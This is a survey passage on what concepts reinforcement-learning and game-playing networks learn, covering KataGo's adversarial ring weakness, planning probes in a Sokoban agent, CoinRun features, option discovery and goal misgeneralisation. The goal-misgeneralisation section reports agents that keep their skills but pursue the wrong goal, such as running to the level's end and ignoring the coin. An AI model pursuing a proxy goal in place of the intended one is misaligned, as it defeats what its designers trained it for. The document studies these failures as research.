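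KataGo responds to rings in some way. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. A few channels (groups of units) in the 26th layer responded very differently to the two positions, but earlier layers did not. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels. This doesn't establish that KataGo has a concept of a ring, because the difference could simply be part of how it forms its mistaken judgement.

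In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried to remove the weakness. They trained KataGo against nine successive adversaries, and it learned to beat each one, but a newly trained adversary still won 81% of games at a moderate level of search. The new attacks used rings of slightly different shapes, which people found about as easy to handle as the old ones. KataGo seems to have learned particular shapes rather than the general rule that people learn. Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly, didn't solve the problem either.

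### Is self-play to blame?

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges. But networks trained on human games can have the same weakness. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. One had ten convolutional blocks, and the other had seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks. In games that began with a ring already on the board, the adversary succeeded against the convolutional network 70% of the time and against the mixed one 24% of the time.

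People seldom build such rings, so human games may give a network as little practice with them as self-play does. Both kinds of training could then share a gap in their data. Ju and colleagues' networks learned from the same games, so the difference between them must come from their design.

The network's design also affected how well a probe could predict the outcome of a ladder. Ju and colleagues froze both networks and trained an added output to predict whether a group caught in a ladder would escape. The probe was right 59% of the time with the convolutional network and 80% with the mixed one. Half of the groups escaped, but the test counted uncertain answers as wrong, so 59% may be further above chance than it looks. Predicting escape is harder than the task Tomlin and colleagues used, which was only to predict whether a move would start or continue a ladder. Even on that easier task,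 ladders had the lowest scores of the four board patterns Tomlin and colleagues tested, and their imitation network often played ladders badly.

### Imitation and calculation

Imitation networks have improved since 2022. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes one, released in July 2024, that predicts human moves for a chosen rank and historical period. In an example from KataGo's release notes, it predicts that a beginner will follow the opponent's last move, that a 1-dan amateur will play moves that show a sense of good local shape, and that a 9-dan player will strike a specific weak point. Researchers could improve on the 2022 comparison by probing this network alongside a KataGo self-play network and varying the rank, as with Maia-3 in chess. There seems to be no published study of this kind.

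The release notes compare the network's predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading". Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, measured what reading adds by training a small model to adjust the network's predictions, either with or without the results of a KataGo search. The search results made almost no difference for strong amateurs, but for professionals they reduced the error by 1.8% in games from 2014–15 and by 2.2% in games from 2025. Most of the earlier games predate strong Go programs, so players copying computer moves can't explain the improvement. Carlson concludes that the imitation network captures how experts recognise good moves but not how they check them by calculation.

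KataGo's search relies on a network trained by self-play, so some of the improvement could come from what that network had learned about Go. Jacob and colleagues avoided this problem by running a short search with a network trained only on professional games. The search alone slightly raised the share of professional moves the network predicted, from 57.8% to 58.5%, and most of the search settings they tried also made the network play better.

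## Sokoban and CoinRun: plans and objects in agents trained on reward

The Hex agent could pass some of its tests just by searching through moves until it found one that didn't lose. An agent without a search program has to do any planning inside its network. Researchers have found good evidence of such planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes.

A Sokoban level has walls, four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight grid, and the player has to push every box onto a target. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there for good. The agent earns 1 for each box it puts on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses 0.1 for every step.

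The agent is a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each of its three layers has a memory of 32 numbers for every square of the board. The layers run three times before each move, and researchers call each run a tick. The DRC is model-free, which means it isn't given a model of the game or trained to predict the next position. At Sokoban, it still rivals MuZero, which plans with a learned model.

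### The future of each square

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looks for two concepts in the DRC's memory. For each square, one is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the other is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept takes the value "never" if the agent won't do this again. Both depend on the agent's later moves, so Bush and colleagues could label a position only after watching the rest of the game.

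They trained linear probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. Each probe read one layer's memory at a single square, so it had only 160 weights. Baseline probes read the raw board instead. Since "never" is the right answer for most squares, plain accuracy would be misleading. Bush and colleagues therefore calculated an F1 score for each of the five possible answers,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

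and averaged the five. Here $P$ is the share of the probe's uses of an answer that are correct, and $R$ is the share of the squares with that answer that the probe finds.

The probes on the agent's memory did far better than the baseline for both concepts and in all three layers. Letting the probes also read the eight neighbouring squares barely helped, although it helped the baseline a lot. The agent therefore seems to store the plan for each square at the matching position in its memory. The DRC's design favours this, because its memory has the same layout as the board even before training. An agent with a different design might store the same plan in a form these probes would miss.

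Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and tested similar probes on hard levels. The probes' F1 score was 86.4% for the boxes' directions and 72.3% for the agent's own. The box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

### How a plan forms

Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, which usually formed routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In one level, the arrows first showed a short route that was blocked, then a longer one that worked. In another, the agent switched which target a box was heading for. Bush and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so we can't tell from them how often the agent revises its plans.

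A more systematic test kept the agent still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' average score rose over those ticks, so the plan in the agent's memory came to match its later actions more closely. In Taufeeque and colleagues' tests, keeping the agent still for six steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%. Without this extra time, the agent failed some levels that it otherwise solved, and in those levels it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

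Early in a level, the agent also gains time to plan by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plans were worse than usual when it began to circle (an F1 score of 51%, against 68% at comparable moments) and then improved faster than usual. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When they retrained it with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty, it often stood still instead.

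Bush and colleagues also compared versions of the agent saved during training. Those with more readable plans gained more from thinking time. This is weaker evidence than the rest, since many things improve together during training.

### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short one. They then edited its memory $g$ at particular squares by adding the probe's direction $w_k$ for answer $k$:

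$$g' = g + w_k.$$

They added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rate over 200 levels of each kind, with random directions of similar size for comparison.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
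| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These levels were simple, and Bush and colleagues made each set by reflecting and rotating 25 designs. On hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found that editing a box's direction changed the agent's action as intended 49.3% of the time. The rate was 82.5% if any of the three other directions counted, as long as it didn't lead to an obvious dead end. For edits to the agent's own direction, the two rates were 7.1% and 20.7%.

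*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) suggests why. The agent's own direction matters only when it isn't pushing a box, and the tests included many moments when it was pushing one.

### Reading the plan without a probe

The same study found that probes were unnecessary. The DRC's memory has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board, and 59 of them represent paths. A channel for pushing boxes right, for example, is active at the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Erasing the information the 59 path channels carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

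Because the plan is so easy to read, Taufeeque and colleagues could trace how the network's weights build it. The process has four parts:

1. Boxes and targets activate the path channels on nearby squares.
2. Other weights copy this activity one square further in the direction of travel, or back from the target, and sometimes round a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked path and erases it.
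4. Where two paths leave a box in different directions, the more active one suppresses the other.

In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections responsible for the last step left both routes active. Taufeeque and colleagues also multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which let an agent trained on small boards solve a 40-by-40 level. They did most of this work on one network, but found the main components in four others. They couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

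The weights that move activity one square to the right contain part of a model of the game, because a box moves one square right when the agent pushes it that way. So the agent learned some of the rules by acting, without being trained to predict. This fits the theorem that agents with enough goals must have a world model, though here the evidence comes from the network's weights.

It is less clear whether the process counts as search. The 2024 study defined search as comparing several plans by their predicted value. It reported, with low confidence, that the DRC doesn't do this, because no probe could find a value for each plan. The later study found competing paths and a way of choosing between them, and likened the activity in the path channels to action values. But this activity doesn't record the penalty for a long path. The network tends to choose a short path because its two ends meet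 sooner.

### What a predictor of the same boards would need

All of these concepts concern the agent's own future. Whether a network trained to predict Sokoban boards would need them depends on its data. If its input is the current board and the next move, it needs to represent how pushing works and where the walls are, but not which box is going to which target.

Now suppose the network has to predict the next board in a skilled player's game without being given the move. The next push depends on the player's route, so working out the route would improve the prediction. Estimating a player's skill helps predict chess moves for a similar reason. This network could learn the concept "the next box here will go right" without any reward, but the concept would be about the player's future pushes rather than the network's own.

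Reward therefore isn't necessary for learning planning concepts. But an agent trained on reward has to discover good routes, while a predictor can learn them from recordings. Leela's look-ahead in chess falls in between, because its network learns to match moves that its own search has found. A direct test in Sokoban would train a second DRC to predict the boards that a skilled DRC produces, then use the same probes and edits on both networks.

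The Sokoban concepts are clearly concepts for acting. "Push this box right from here" describes a square by its role in a plan, and the same square may need a different label once the box has passed. A person solving the puzzle might well think in these terms, but none of these studies compared the agent with people.

### Coins, enemies and buzzsaws

Agents trained on reward can also learn naming concepts. CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a randomly generated level, avoiding enemies, buzzsaws and lava, to reach a coin at the far end. In 2020, researchers trained a convolutional network on the game with PPO for about two billion steps and looked for the objects it had learned to recognise.

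Reaching the coin is the only source of reward, so the network's value estimate is roughly its estimated chance of finishing the level. The researchers studied the third of its five convolutional layers. They put the layer's activity on a few thousand frames into a matrix $A$, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel, and approximated it as

$$A \approx WH,$$

where neither $W$ nor $H$ has negative entries. Each row of $H$ is a group of channels that tend to be active together, and $W$ gives the strength of each group at each position. They then estimated how much each group raised or lowered the value, and named it from the image patches that activated it most.

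Some groups responded to coins, enemies or buzzsaws, and others to parts of the scenery such as the end of a platform. One group responded to both buzzsaws and platforms. The features also helped to explain mistakes. The value once rose from 95% to 98% for a single frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature. Another time it fell from 94% to 85% when the crouching player looked like a buzzsaw.

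To check the names, the researchers edited the network's weights to make it blind to one kind of object at a time. They also tested the original network with the buzzsaws made invisible. Each column of the table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that the agent failed, by cause.

| Cause of failure | Original | Edited for buzzsaws | Edited for left-moving enemies | Invisible buzzsaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
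| Buzzsaw | 0.37 | 12.76 | 0.36 | 32.20 |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16 | 0.16 | 4.69 | 0.05 |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Several causes or other | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Each edit mainly increased deaths from the object it targeted, so the agent uses these features to avoid those objects. But after the buzzsaw edit, the agent still avoided buzzsaws far more often than when they were invisible, so the network must have had other ways to detect them.

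### The diversity hypothesis

The researchers found these features only when they trained the agent on many levels. An agent trained on just 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each one took, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects. They proposed the *diversity hypothesis*, that interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level. CoinRun varies little besides the arrangement of its objects, and the layer that located objects had the clearest features.

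They tested this by training two agents for each number of levels. Two researchers then judged eight features from each agent, without being told how many levels the agent had trained on. The table shows the average results.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
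| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every agent completed over 99% of its training levels, so no one could have predicted from training reward whether an agent's features would make sense to people. The proposed explanation is that a network trained on few levels can memorise them, while one trained on many needs features that also work in new levels, and people are more likely to recognise such features.

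The ratings were rough, though. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on from how smoothly the value changed, and they stopped rating once the trend looked clear. They described the hypothesis as highly unproven.

There seems to be no direct replication. In the closest later work, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) trained networks to predict CoinRun's reward rather than to play the game. The networks had low error on test data but did not adequately represent the relevant features, and they predicted reward badly in unfamiliar situations. This suggests that a network can do well on CoinRun data without forming the concepts people would expect. The result doesn't refute the hypothesis, because Filan changed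 the training objective and didn't test the effect of the number of levels.

The hypothesis concerns the training data, so it would apply to describing as much as to acting. If it is right, an agent with varied experience could have more human-aligned concepts than a predictor trained on a few repetitive scenes.

### The coin or the end of the level?

CoinRun's levels vary in layout, but the coin is always at the end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

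An agent can pick up a misplaced coin by accident, so the number of coins it collects has to be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on preventing this failure, an ordinary agent got the coin in 59.13% of such levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The ordinary agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding hazards. It had trained on 100,000 levels, as many as in the most diverse condition of the 2020 experiment, but although the layouts varied, the coin was always at the end of the level.

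The reward can't separate them either. Let $R$ be the reward for touching the coin and $R'$ a reward for reaching the end. If the coin is always at the end, then on every step that can occur in training

$$R(s,a,s') = R'(s,a,s').$$

Every policy then earns the same return under both rewards, and the algorithm would make the same changes to the weights whether it used $R$ or $R'$. Other things, such as the network's design and how easy each goal is to learn, determine which one the agent learns to pursue. Running right is probably easier, because the agent can do it before the coin comes into view.

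A few exceptions in training can be enough to change which goal an agent learns. When just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, Langosco and colleagues' agents went for the coin much more often. If an agent that ignores the coin still runs into about 55% of misplaced ones, it would miss the coin in only 0.9% of all training levels, so a very small difference in reward had a large effect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was also enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

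Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments required more variety. A mouse learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. Varying the cheese's position within a region around that corner helped, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

The same ambiguity can arise between two visual concepts. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour was no better a guide than shape during training, so the preference must have come from the network or the learning algorithm.

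An agent can learn the wrong concept even if it doesn't perfectly match the right one. One agent was rewarded for opening chests in a game where keys were scarce, and it learned to collect keys. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to pick up keys it couldn't use.

The actor and the critic within one agent can learn different concepts. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to positions near the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. When they made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times, though it would have stopped there if it had shared the critic's goal. In training, going right and reaching the wall had required the same actions.

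The critic ignored the coin, although the agent from 2020 had a coin feature that affected its value estimate. The two agents played slightly different versions of the game, which may partly explain the difference. The coin feature's effect could also have been small, like the three-point rise from the yellow-brown shape. A network may also recognise coins without pursuing them. The editing experiments showed that the 2020 agent used its features for buzzsaws and enemies, but they didn't test its coin feature.

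Training a network to reconstruct CoinRun's images wouldn't necessarily teach it separate concepts for the coin and the end of the level. It would have to draw the coin, but if the coin always appears beside the end wall, a single feature for "the end of the level" could be enough to draw both. Like an agent trained on reward, the network would probably need training examples where the coin and the wall appear apart.

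### Watching the other paddle

In the video game Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth by moving their paddles up and down. The computer opponent in the Atari version follows the ball's height with a small delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were more than 99% correlated. An agent can therefore place its own paddle by watching either the ball or the opponent's paddle.

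Delfosse and colleagues built agents that could use only named concepts, such as the distance between two objects, and turned the learned policies into decision trees. The tree for Pong relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They suggest that the paddle may be the more reliable guide because the ball flickers on the screen.

Delfosse and colleagues then hid the opponent's paddle while the opponent kept playing. Both their own agents and ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play. Maps of which parts of the screen mattered to the ordinary agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible and did not reveal the problem. The screen without the second paddle was also unfamiliar, which may have contributed to the ordinary agents' failure. However, when they removed the opponent from their own agent's list of concepts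 and retrained it, it played well with or without the paddle visible.

*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) gave an earlier sign of this in a custom version of Pong. It suggested that agents trained against an opponent that always follows the ball use the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position. It described such agents as unsuitable for playing against people, who don't move so predictably.

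Models trained to predict the screen can also do badly in Pong. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examined five agents that learn partly by practising inside a learned model of the game. The agents played well, but their models were poor when tested separately, and similar gaps were common across 26 Atari games. Giving more weight to reconstructing the parts of the screen that matter for the task made the Pong models more useful for training new agents in four designs. As in Breakout, a network trained to reconstruct the whole screen is barely penalised for getting the tiny ball wrong. In Pong, an agent trained on reward may neglect the ball too, because it can rely on the opponent's paddle instead.

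## Options: skills found from reward and from prediction

The arrows in the Sokoban agent's memory describe single steps and pushes. Someone explaining the same plan would probably use larger units, such as "get the top box onto the left target, then fetch the other one". Reinforcement learning formalizes such units as options. Researchers have tried to make agents discover options from reward, the layout of their environment and recordings of other agents.

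### What an option is

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an option as a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The start set $I$ contains the states in which the agent may choose the option. The policy $\pi$ selects actions while the option runs, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the option stops on reaching state $s$. An option for opening a door might start wherever there is a door, reach for, grasp and turn the knob, and stop once the door is open. A single action is an option that always stops after one step, so an agent can choose between single actions and longer options in the same way.

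A standard test environment is a grid of four rooms. Suppose each room is five squares by five, and each pair of neighbouring rooms shares a doorway one square wide in the middle of the wall. "Go to the top doorway" is an option. Its start set is the two rooms on either side, its policy takes the shortest path, and it stops at the doorway. Walking from the top-left corner of the grid to the bottom-right corner takes twenty moves, each a separate decision. An agent with options for reaching doorways needs nine decisions, two for the options that take it to the last room's doorway and seven for single moves from there to the corner.

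Here a person supplied the options. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) reviews how an agent might find them itself, and says it is still unclear what makes a set of options good. The main proposals lead to different skills in the four rooms.

### Doorways as bottlenecks

One proposal is to look for bottlenecks, the few states an agent must pass through to reach a larger region. Betweenness measures this by counting shortest paths:

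$$b(v) = \sum_{s \ne t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}},$$

where $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths from $s$ to $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$. In the grid above, counting each pair of squares once, every doorway scores at least 1,250, while the outer corner of a room scores about 2.7. An agent that creates an option for each high-scoring square will learn to go to doorways.

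This calculation uses only the connections between squares, not reward, so the same doorway stays useful when the goal moves around the next room. An older method depends on goals because it looks for states that are common in successful attempts and rare in failed ones. With a single goal, it may miss doorways that don't lead to that goal. A later version looks for states that the agent visits repeatedly while solving many tasks, so here too a wider range of goals gives a more general concept.

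Bottlenecks are harder to find outside small grids, because most of the methods need an explicit graph of the states.

### Options trained on reward

The option-critic, which Bacon and colleagues introduced in 2017, learns the policies and stopping rules of its options directly from the task's reward. To decide whether option $o$ should stop in state $s$, it uses

$$A(s,o) = q(s,o) - v(s),$$

where $q(s,o)$ is the value of continuing with the option and $v(s)$ is the average value of the options the agent might choose there. Training makes stopping more likely where $A$ is negative.

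If the agent always chooses the best available option, $v(s)$ is the highest of the options' values, so $A$ can never be positive. Training then never favours continuing an option, and a small error in the estimates is enough to make it favour stopping. Options often shrink to a single step for this reason. In other runs, the agent uses one option for the whole task. The agent can earn full reward either way, because single actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process.

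A common remedy is to add a fixed penalty for switching. If continuing is worth 0.80 and the average is 0.82, the agent would normally learn to stop, because the difference is $-0.02$. With a switching penalty of 0.05, the difference becomes $-0.02 + 0.05 = 0.03$, and the agent learns to continue. But someone has to choose the penalty for each environment, and Klissarov and colleagues describe finding a general solution as an open problem.

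When the option-critic avoids this collapse, its skills can make sense to people. In some experiments, options tended to stop at bottlenecks, and options learned in the four rooms helped the agent when the goal moved. An agent can therefore learn the concept of a doorway from reward, but less reliably than from a direct analysis of how the rooms connect.

### Options from the shape of the environment

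Eigenoptions also start from the connections between states. Let $\mathbf{A}$ be a matrix that records which squares are neighbours, and $\mathbf{D}$ a diagonal matrix with the number of neighbours of each square. The normalised graph Laplacian is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbf{D}^{-1/2}(\mathbf{D} - \mathbf{A})\mathbf{D}^{-1/2}.$$

Each of its eigenvectors $e$ assigns a number to every square. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues reflect the large-scale layout, because their numbers change slowly within a room. One of them might run from about −1 in the top-left room, through 0 in the two side rooms, to about 1 in the bottom-right room. The corresponding eigenoption rewards the agent with $e(s') - e(s)$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$, and it stops when no further gain is possible. From the top-left room, it would take the agent through two doorways, without stopping at either, to somewhere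 inside the bottom-right room.

The designer can also use the same eigenvector to find the doorways, because its values change most sharply there. So whether the agent learns "go to the doorway" or "go to the opposite room" depends on how the designer turns the eigenvector into a skill. Eigenoptions are meant to help the agent explore, and crossing the whole grid does that better than stopping at its centre.

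An agent can learn the equivalent of these eigenvectors by prediction. The successor representation records how often the agent expects to visit each state in the future:

$$\Psi(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{S_t = s'\} \;\Big|\; S_0 = s\Big].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the agent is in $s'$ and 0 otherwise. The eigenvectors of $\Psi$ correspond to those of the Laplacian, so an agent can acquire a skill for crossing the grid by learning to predict its own movements, without any reward. Neural networks that approximate the eigenvectors have extended the method to Atari games and three-dimensional mazes. A recent variant includes reward in the representation, and its options explore differently around areas with negative reward.

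### Skills that are easy to tell apart

DIAYN (short for "Diversity is all you need") looks for skills that an observer could identify from the states they visit. The agent draws a skill $z$ at random and follows it for a while. A second network, the discriminator, then estimates from each visited state $s$ which skill is running. The skill's reward is

$$r^z(s) = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z),$$

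where $q(z \mid s)$ is the discriminator's estimate and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that skill. The agent also gets a bonus for acting randomly within each skill.

Suppose four equally likely skills each stay in a different room. The discriminator then identifies the skill with certainty, and each skill earns a reward of $\log 1 - \log 0.25 \approx 1.39$ per step. If all four skills pass through a doorway equally often, the discriminator assigns each a probability of 0.25 there, and the reward is $\log 0.25 - \log 0.25 = 0$. DIAYN therefore doesn't reward the shared use that makes a doorway a bottleneck.

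Four skills that stay in different corners of one room would also earn 1.39 per step, so the reward doesn't favour rooms over corners. Klissarov and colleagues note that skills learned this way tend to cover only small areas. DIAYN's skills can also have unpredictable effects, which makes them hard to combine. A later method, DADS, instead rewards skills whose next states are easy to predict once the skill is known but hard to predict otherwise.

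### Which of these skills would people name?

| How the agent finds options | Likely skill in the four rooms | A possible everyday name |
|---|---|---|
| Bottlenecks | go to a doorway | "leave the room" |
| Reward (option-critic) | go to a doorway, take one step, or do the whole task | "leave the room", or no new name |
| Eigenoptions | cross to a distant room | "go to the far room" |
| DIAYN | stay where no other skill goes | often none |

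The names in the last column are guesses, as is usual in this field. Researchers plot where an option goes or stops and judge whether it looks sensible. These plots are good evidence for doorways, because a graph measure identifies doorways independently of anyone's judgement, but weak evidence for DIAYN, because they may show only that the skills go in different directions.

Some evidence suggests that people learn in related ways. Klissarov and colleagues cite studies in which the successor representation explains some human behaviour. They also cite work suggesting that children playing certain video games act as if they were trying to maximise their control over what happens, which is the aim behind DIAYN. But people could explore like one of these algorithms and still divide their actions into different skills than the algorithm does. A direct test would be to show people recordings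 of the options and measure whether they agree on where each skill ends and what to call it.

Discovering a good set of options can take more experience than solving one task without them, which also limits which concepts an agent is likely to acquire. Discovery is most worthwhile for an agent that expects many tasks in the same environment, or that can learn its skills from existing recordings.

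### From skills to symbols

Skills can also determine which distinctions between states an agent needs. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) gives the example of a robot on a grid that has to fetch a key and open a lock. The problem gets much harder on a larger grid, and harder again for a real robot with cameras and joints. But if the robot has skills for approaching the key and the lock, picking up the key and using it, four yes-or-no facts are enough for planning in every version: whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open.

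In their theory, a symbol is a name for a set of states and a test for whether the current state is in that set. Their earlier paper, *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, proved that symbols for the conditions and effects of an agent's actions are necessary and sufficient for planning with those actions.

Suppose a robot wants a bottle from behind a locked door and has three skills.

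| Skill | Where it can start | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock | door closed, key in hand | door becomes unlocked |
| Open | door closed and unlocked | door becomes open |
| Take the bottle | door open | bottle in hand |

The robot begins with the key in hand and the door closed and locked. The plan "open, then take the bottle" fails at the first step, because this state is outside the start set of "open". The plan "unlock, open, take the bottle" works, because each skill leaves the robot inside the start set of the next. The robot can check both plans without predicting any camera images. It also doesn't need to represent the door's colour, although a robot with a skill for repainting red doors would need a symbol for it.

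When skills sometimes fail, the robot needs probabilities over states instead of fixed sets. If opening the door leaves enough room for the arm 90% of the time, and the grasp then succeeds 95% of the time, both steps succeed about 86% of the time.

Konidaris and colleagues tested the theory on a mobile robot with an arm. The robot ran its skills, recorded its map location, joint angles and three-dimensional scans, and learned its own symbols from the data. One symbol marked states in which a cupboard door was open, and the robot needed this symbol to work out whether it could pick up a bottle inside.

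People would call this symbol "the door is open", but its boundary depends on the robot's skills. If the robot's arm needs a gap of 30 centimetres, a door open 10 centimetres counts as closed. A person with a thinner arm might count the same door as open. The symbol is therefore a concept learned for acting that largely overlaps with a concept learned for describing.

The theory assumes that the agent already has its skills, so people chose the robot's skills, such as picking up a bottle. That choice probably explains much of why the resulting symbols are easy to name. An agent with DIAYN's skills would need symbols for where each skill could start and end, and those symbols might not match any human concept.

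### Carrying a skill to a new task

A symbol learned in this way may be useless in another task. *From Skills to Symbols* ties its symbols to the task in which the agent learned them, and *Learning Portable Representations* calls this a major shortcoming. For example, if the test for "at the door" depends on a position on the map, it will fail in another building.

*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026, reporting research from 2018 to 2021) describes states by predictions instead. It starts with outcomes, which are compact observations that matter for reward but aren't specific to any one task. The agent represents its situation by which outcomes it predicts. Two doors in different buildings have different coordinates and perhaps different colours, but if using a key would have the same results at both, the agent can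 represent both situations the same way.

They proved that a policy based on such groupings can transfer without loss between tasks in which reacting to the current state gives no advantage over following a fixed plan. But a policy transfers only to situations that the old and new tasks have in common, so it may not cover much of the new task. To get around this, Vereecken and colleagues divided behaviour into options that use the predictive description. The agent can reuse these options separately and combine them. Options learned from demonstrations considerably sped up learning in new tasks.

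As in MuZero, the agent predicts what is relevant to reward, so its description of doors and keys can leave out colour. The improvement in learning is evidence that the skills are reusable, but it doesn't establish that people would divide the task in the same places.

### Long-lasting actions inside a predictor

A network may also learn skills from recordings without anyone building options into it. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, using tasks in which an agent has to visit coloured squares in a given order. Visiting a wrong colour ends the attempt, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only for completing the whole sequence. One version uses a seven-by-seven grid with eight colours. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant walks between four colours,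 and the network controls the torque at each of the robot's eight joints.

They trained sequence models on recordings of skilled agents. The recordings contained observations $o$ and actions $a$ but no rewards and no labels for the goal. The models learned to minimise

$$\sum_t \big[-\ln p(a_t \mid o_{1:t}) - \lambda \ln p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t})\big].$$

The first term is ordinary imitation learning, and the second adds prediction of the next observation. The weight $\lambda$ was at most 0.01 for the grid but 10 for the ant, so the ant's model also had to learn a good deal about what the ant would observe next.

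These recordings showed goal-directed behaviour. On the grid, a program that calculated shortest paths produced it. For the ant, it came from an agent trained by reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for moving towards the next colour. The ant's model never received a reward, but it learned to imitate behaviour that reward had shaped. Knowing that an agent is heading for blue makes its next several moves easier to predict. If the recordings had shown aimless wandering, the model would have had no destination to infer.

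Linear probes found information about the destination in the grid model. The sequences consisted of four fixed pairs of colours, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The probes' accuracy rose from 30% in the early layers to about 50% in the middle ones. It couldn't reach 100% because the first steps towards two colours are often the same.

Kobayashi and colleagues then tested whether they could use this information to control the model. They froze its weights and, for each destination, learned a matrix $U$ that changed the activity $e$ at one layer to $e + Ue$. When they turned on these matrices in the right order, the model completed new sequences with a high success rate. These sequences were longer than the recorded ones, and none of their changes of destination occurred in the recordings. The method worked best in the middle layers, although probes could still decode the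 destination near the output. By that point, the model may already have converted the destination into a particular move.

### Learning when to switch

Training these matrices required labels for the destinations. To do without labels, Kobayashi and colleagues added a second network, the metacontroller, which produces a code $z_t$ of eight numbers that determines $U$ at each step:

$$z_t = \beta_t \tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t) z_{t-1}.$$

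Here $\tilde z_t$ is a proposed new code, and $\beta_t$ is a gate that ranges from 0, which keeps the old code, to 1, which replaces it with the new one. During training, the metacontroller processes each whole recording before proposing codes, since an agent's destination may become clear only later. Training rewards accurate predictions of the recorded actions and penalises information in the proposals. When the gate keeps the old code, the proposal can be uninformative without harming the predictions, so training favours sending information only when the destination changes.

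The gate learned to do almost exactly that. It stayed near 0, then jumped to near 1 when the recorded agent turned to a new destination, although nothing in the training penalised frequent switching. Unlike the proposals, the gate uses only past information, so it can also determine when to switch during new behaviour, which makes it a learned version of an option's stopping rule.

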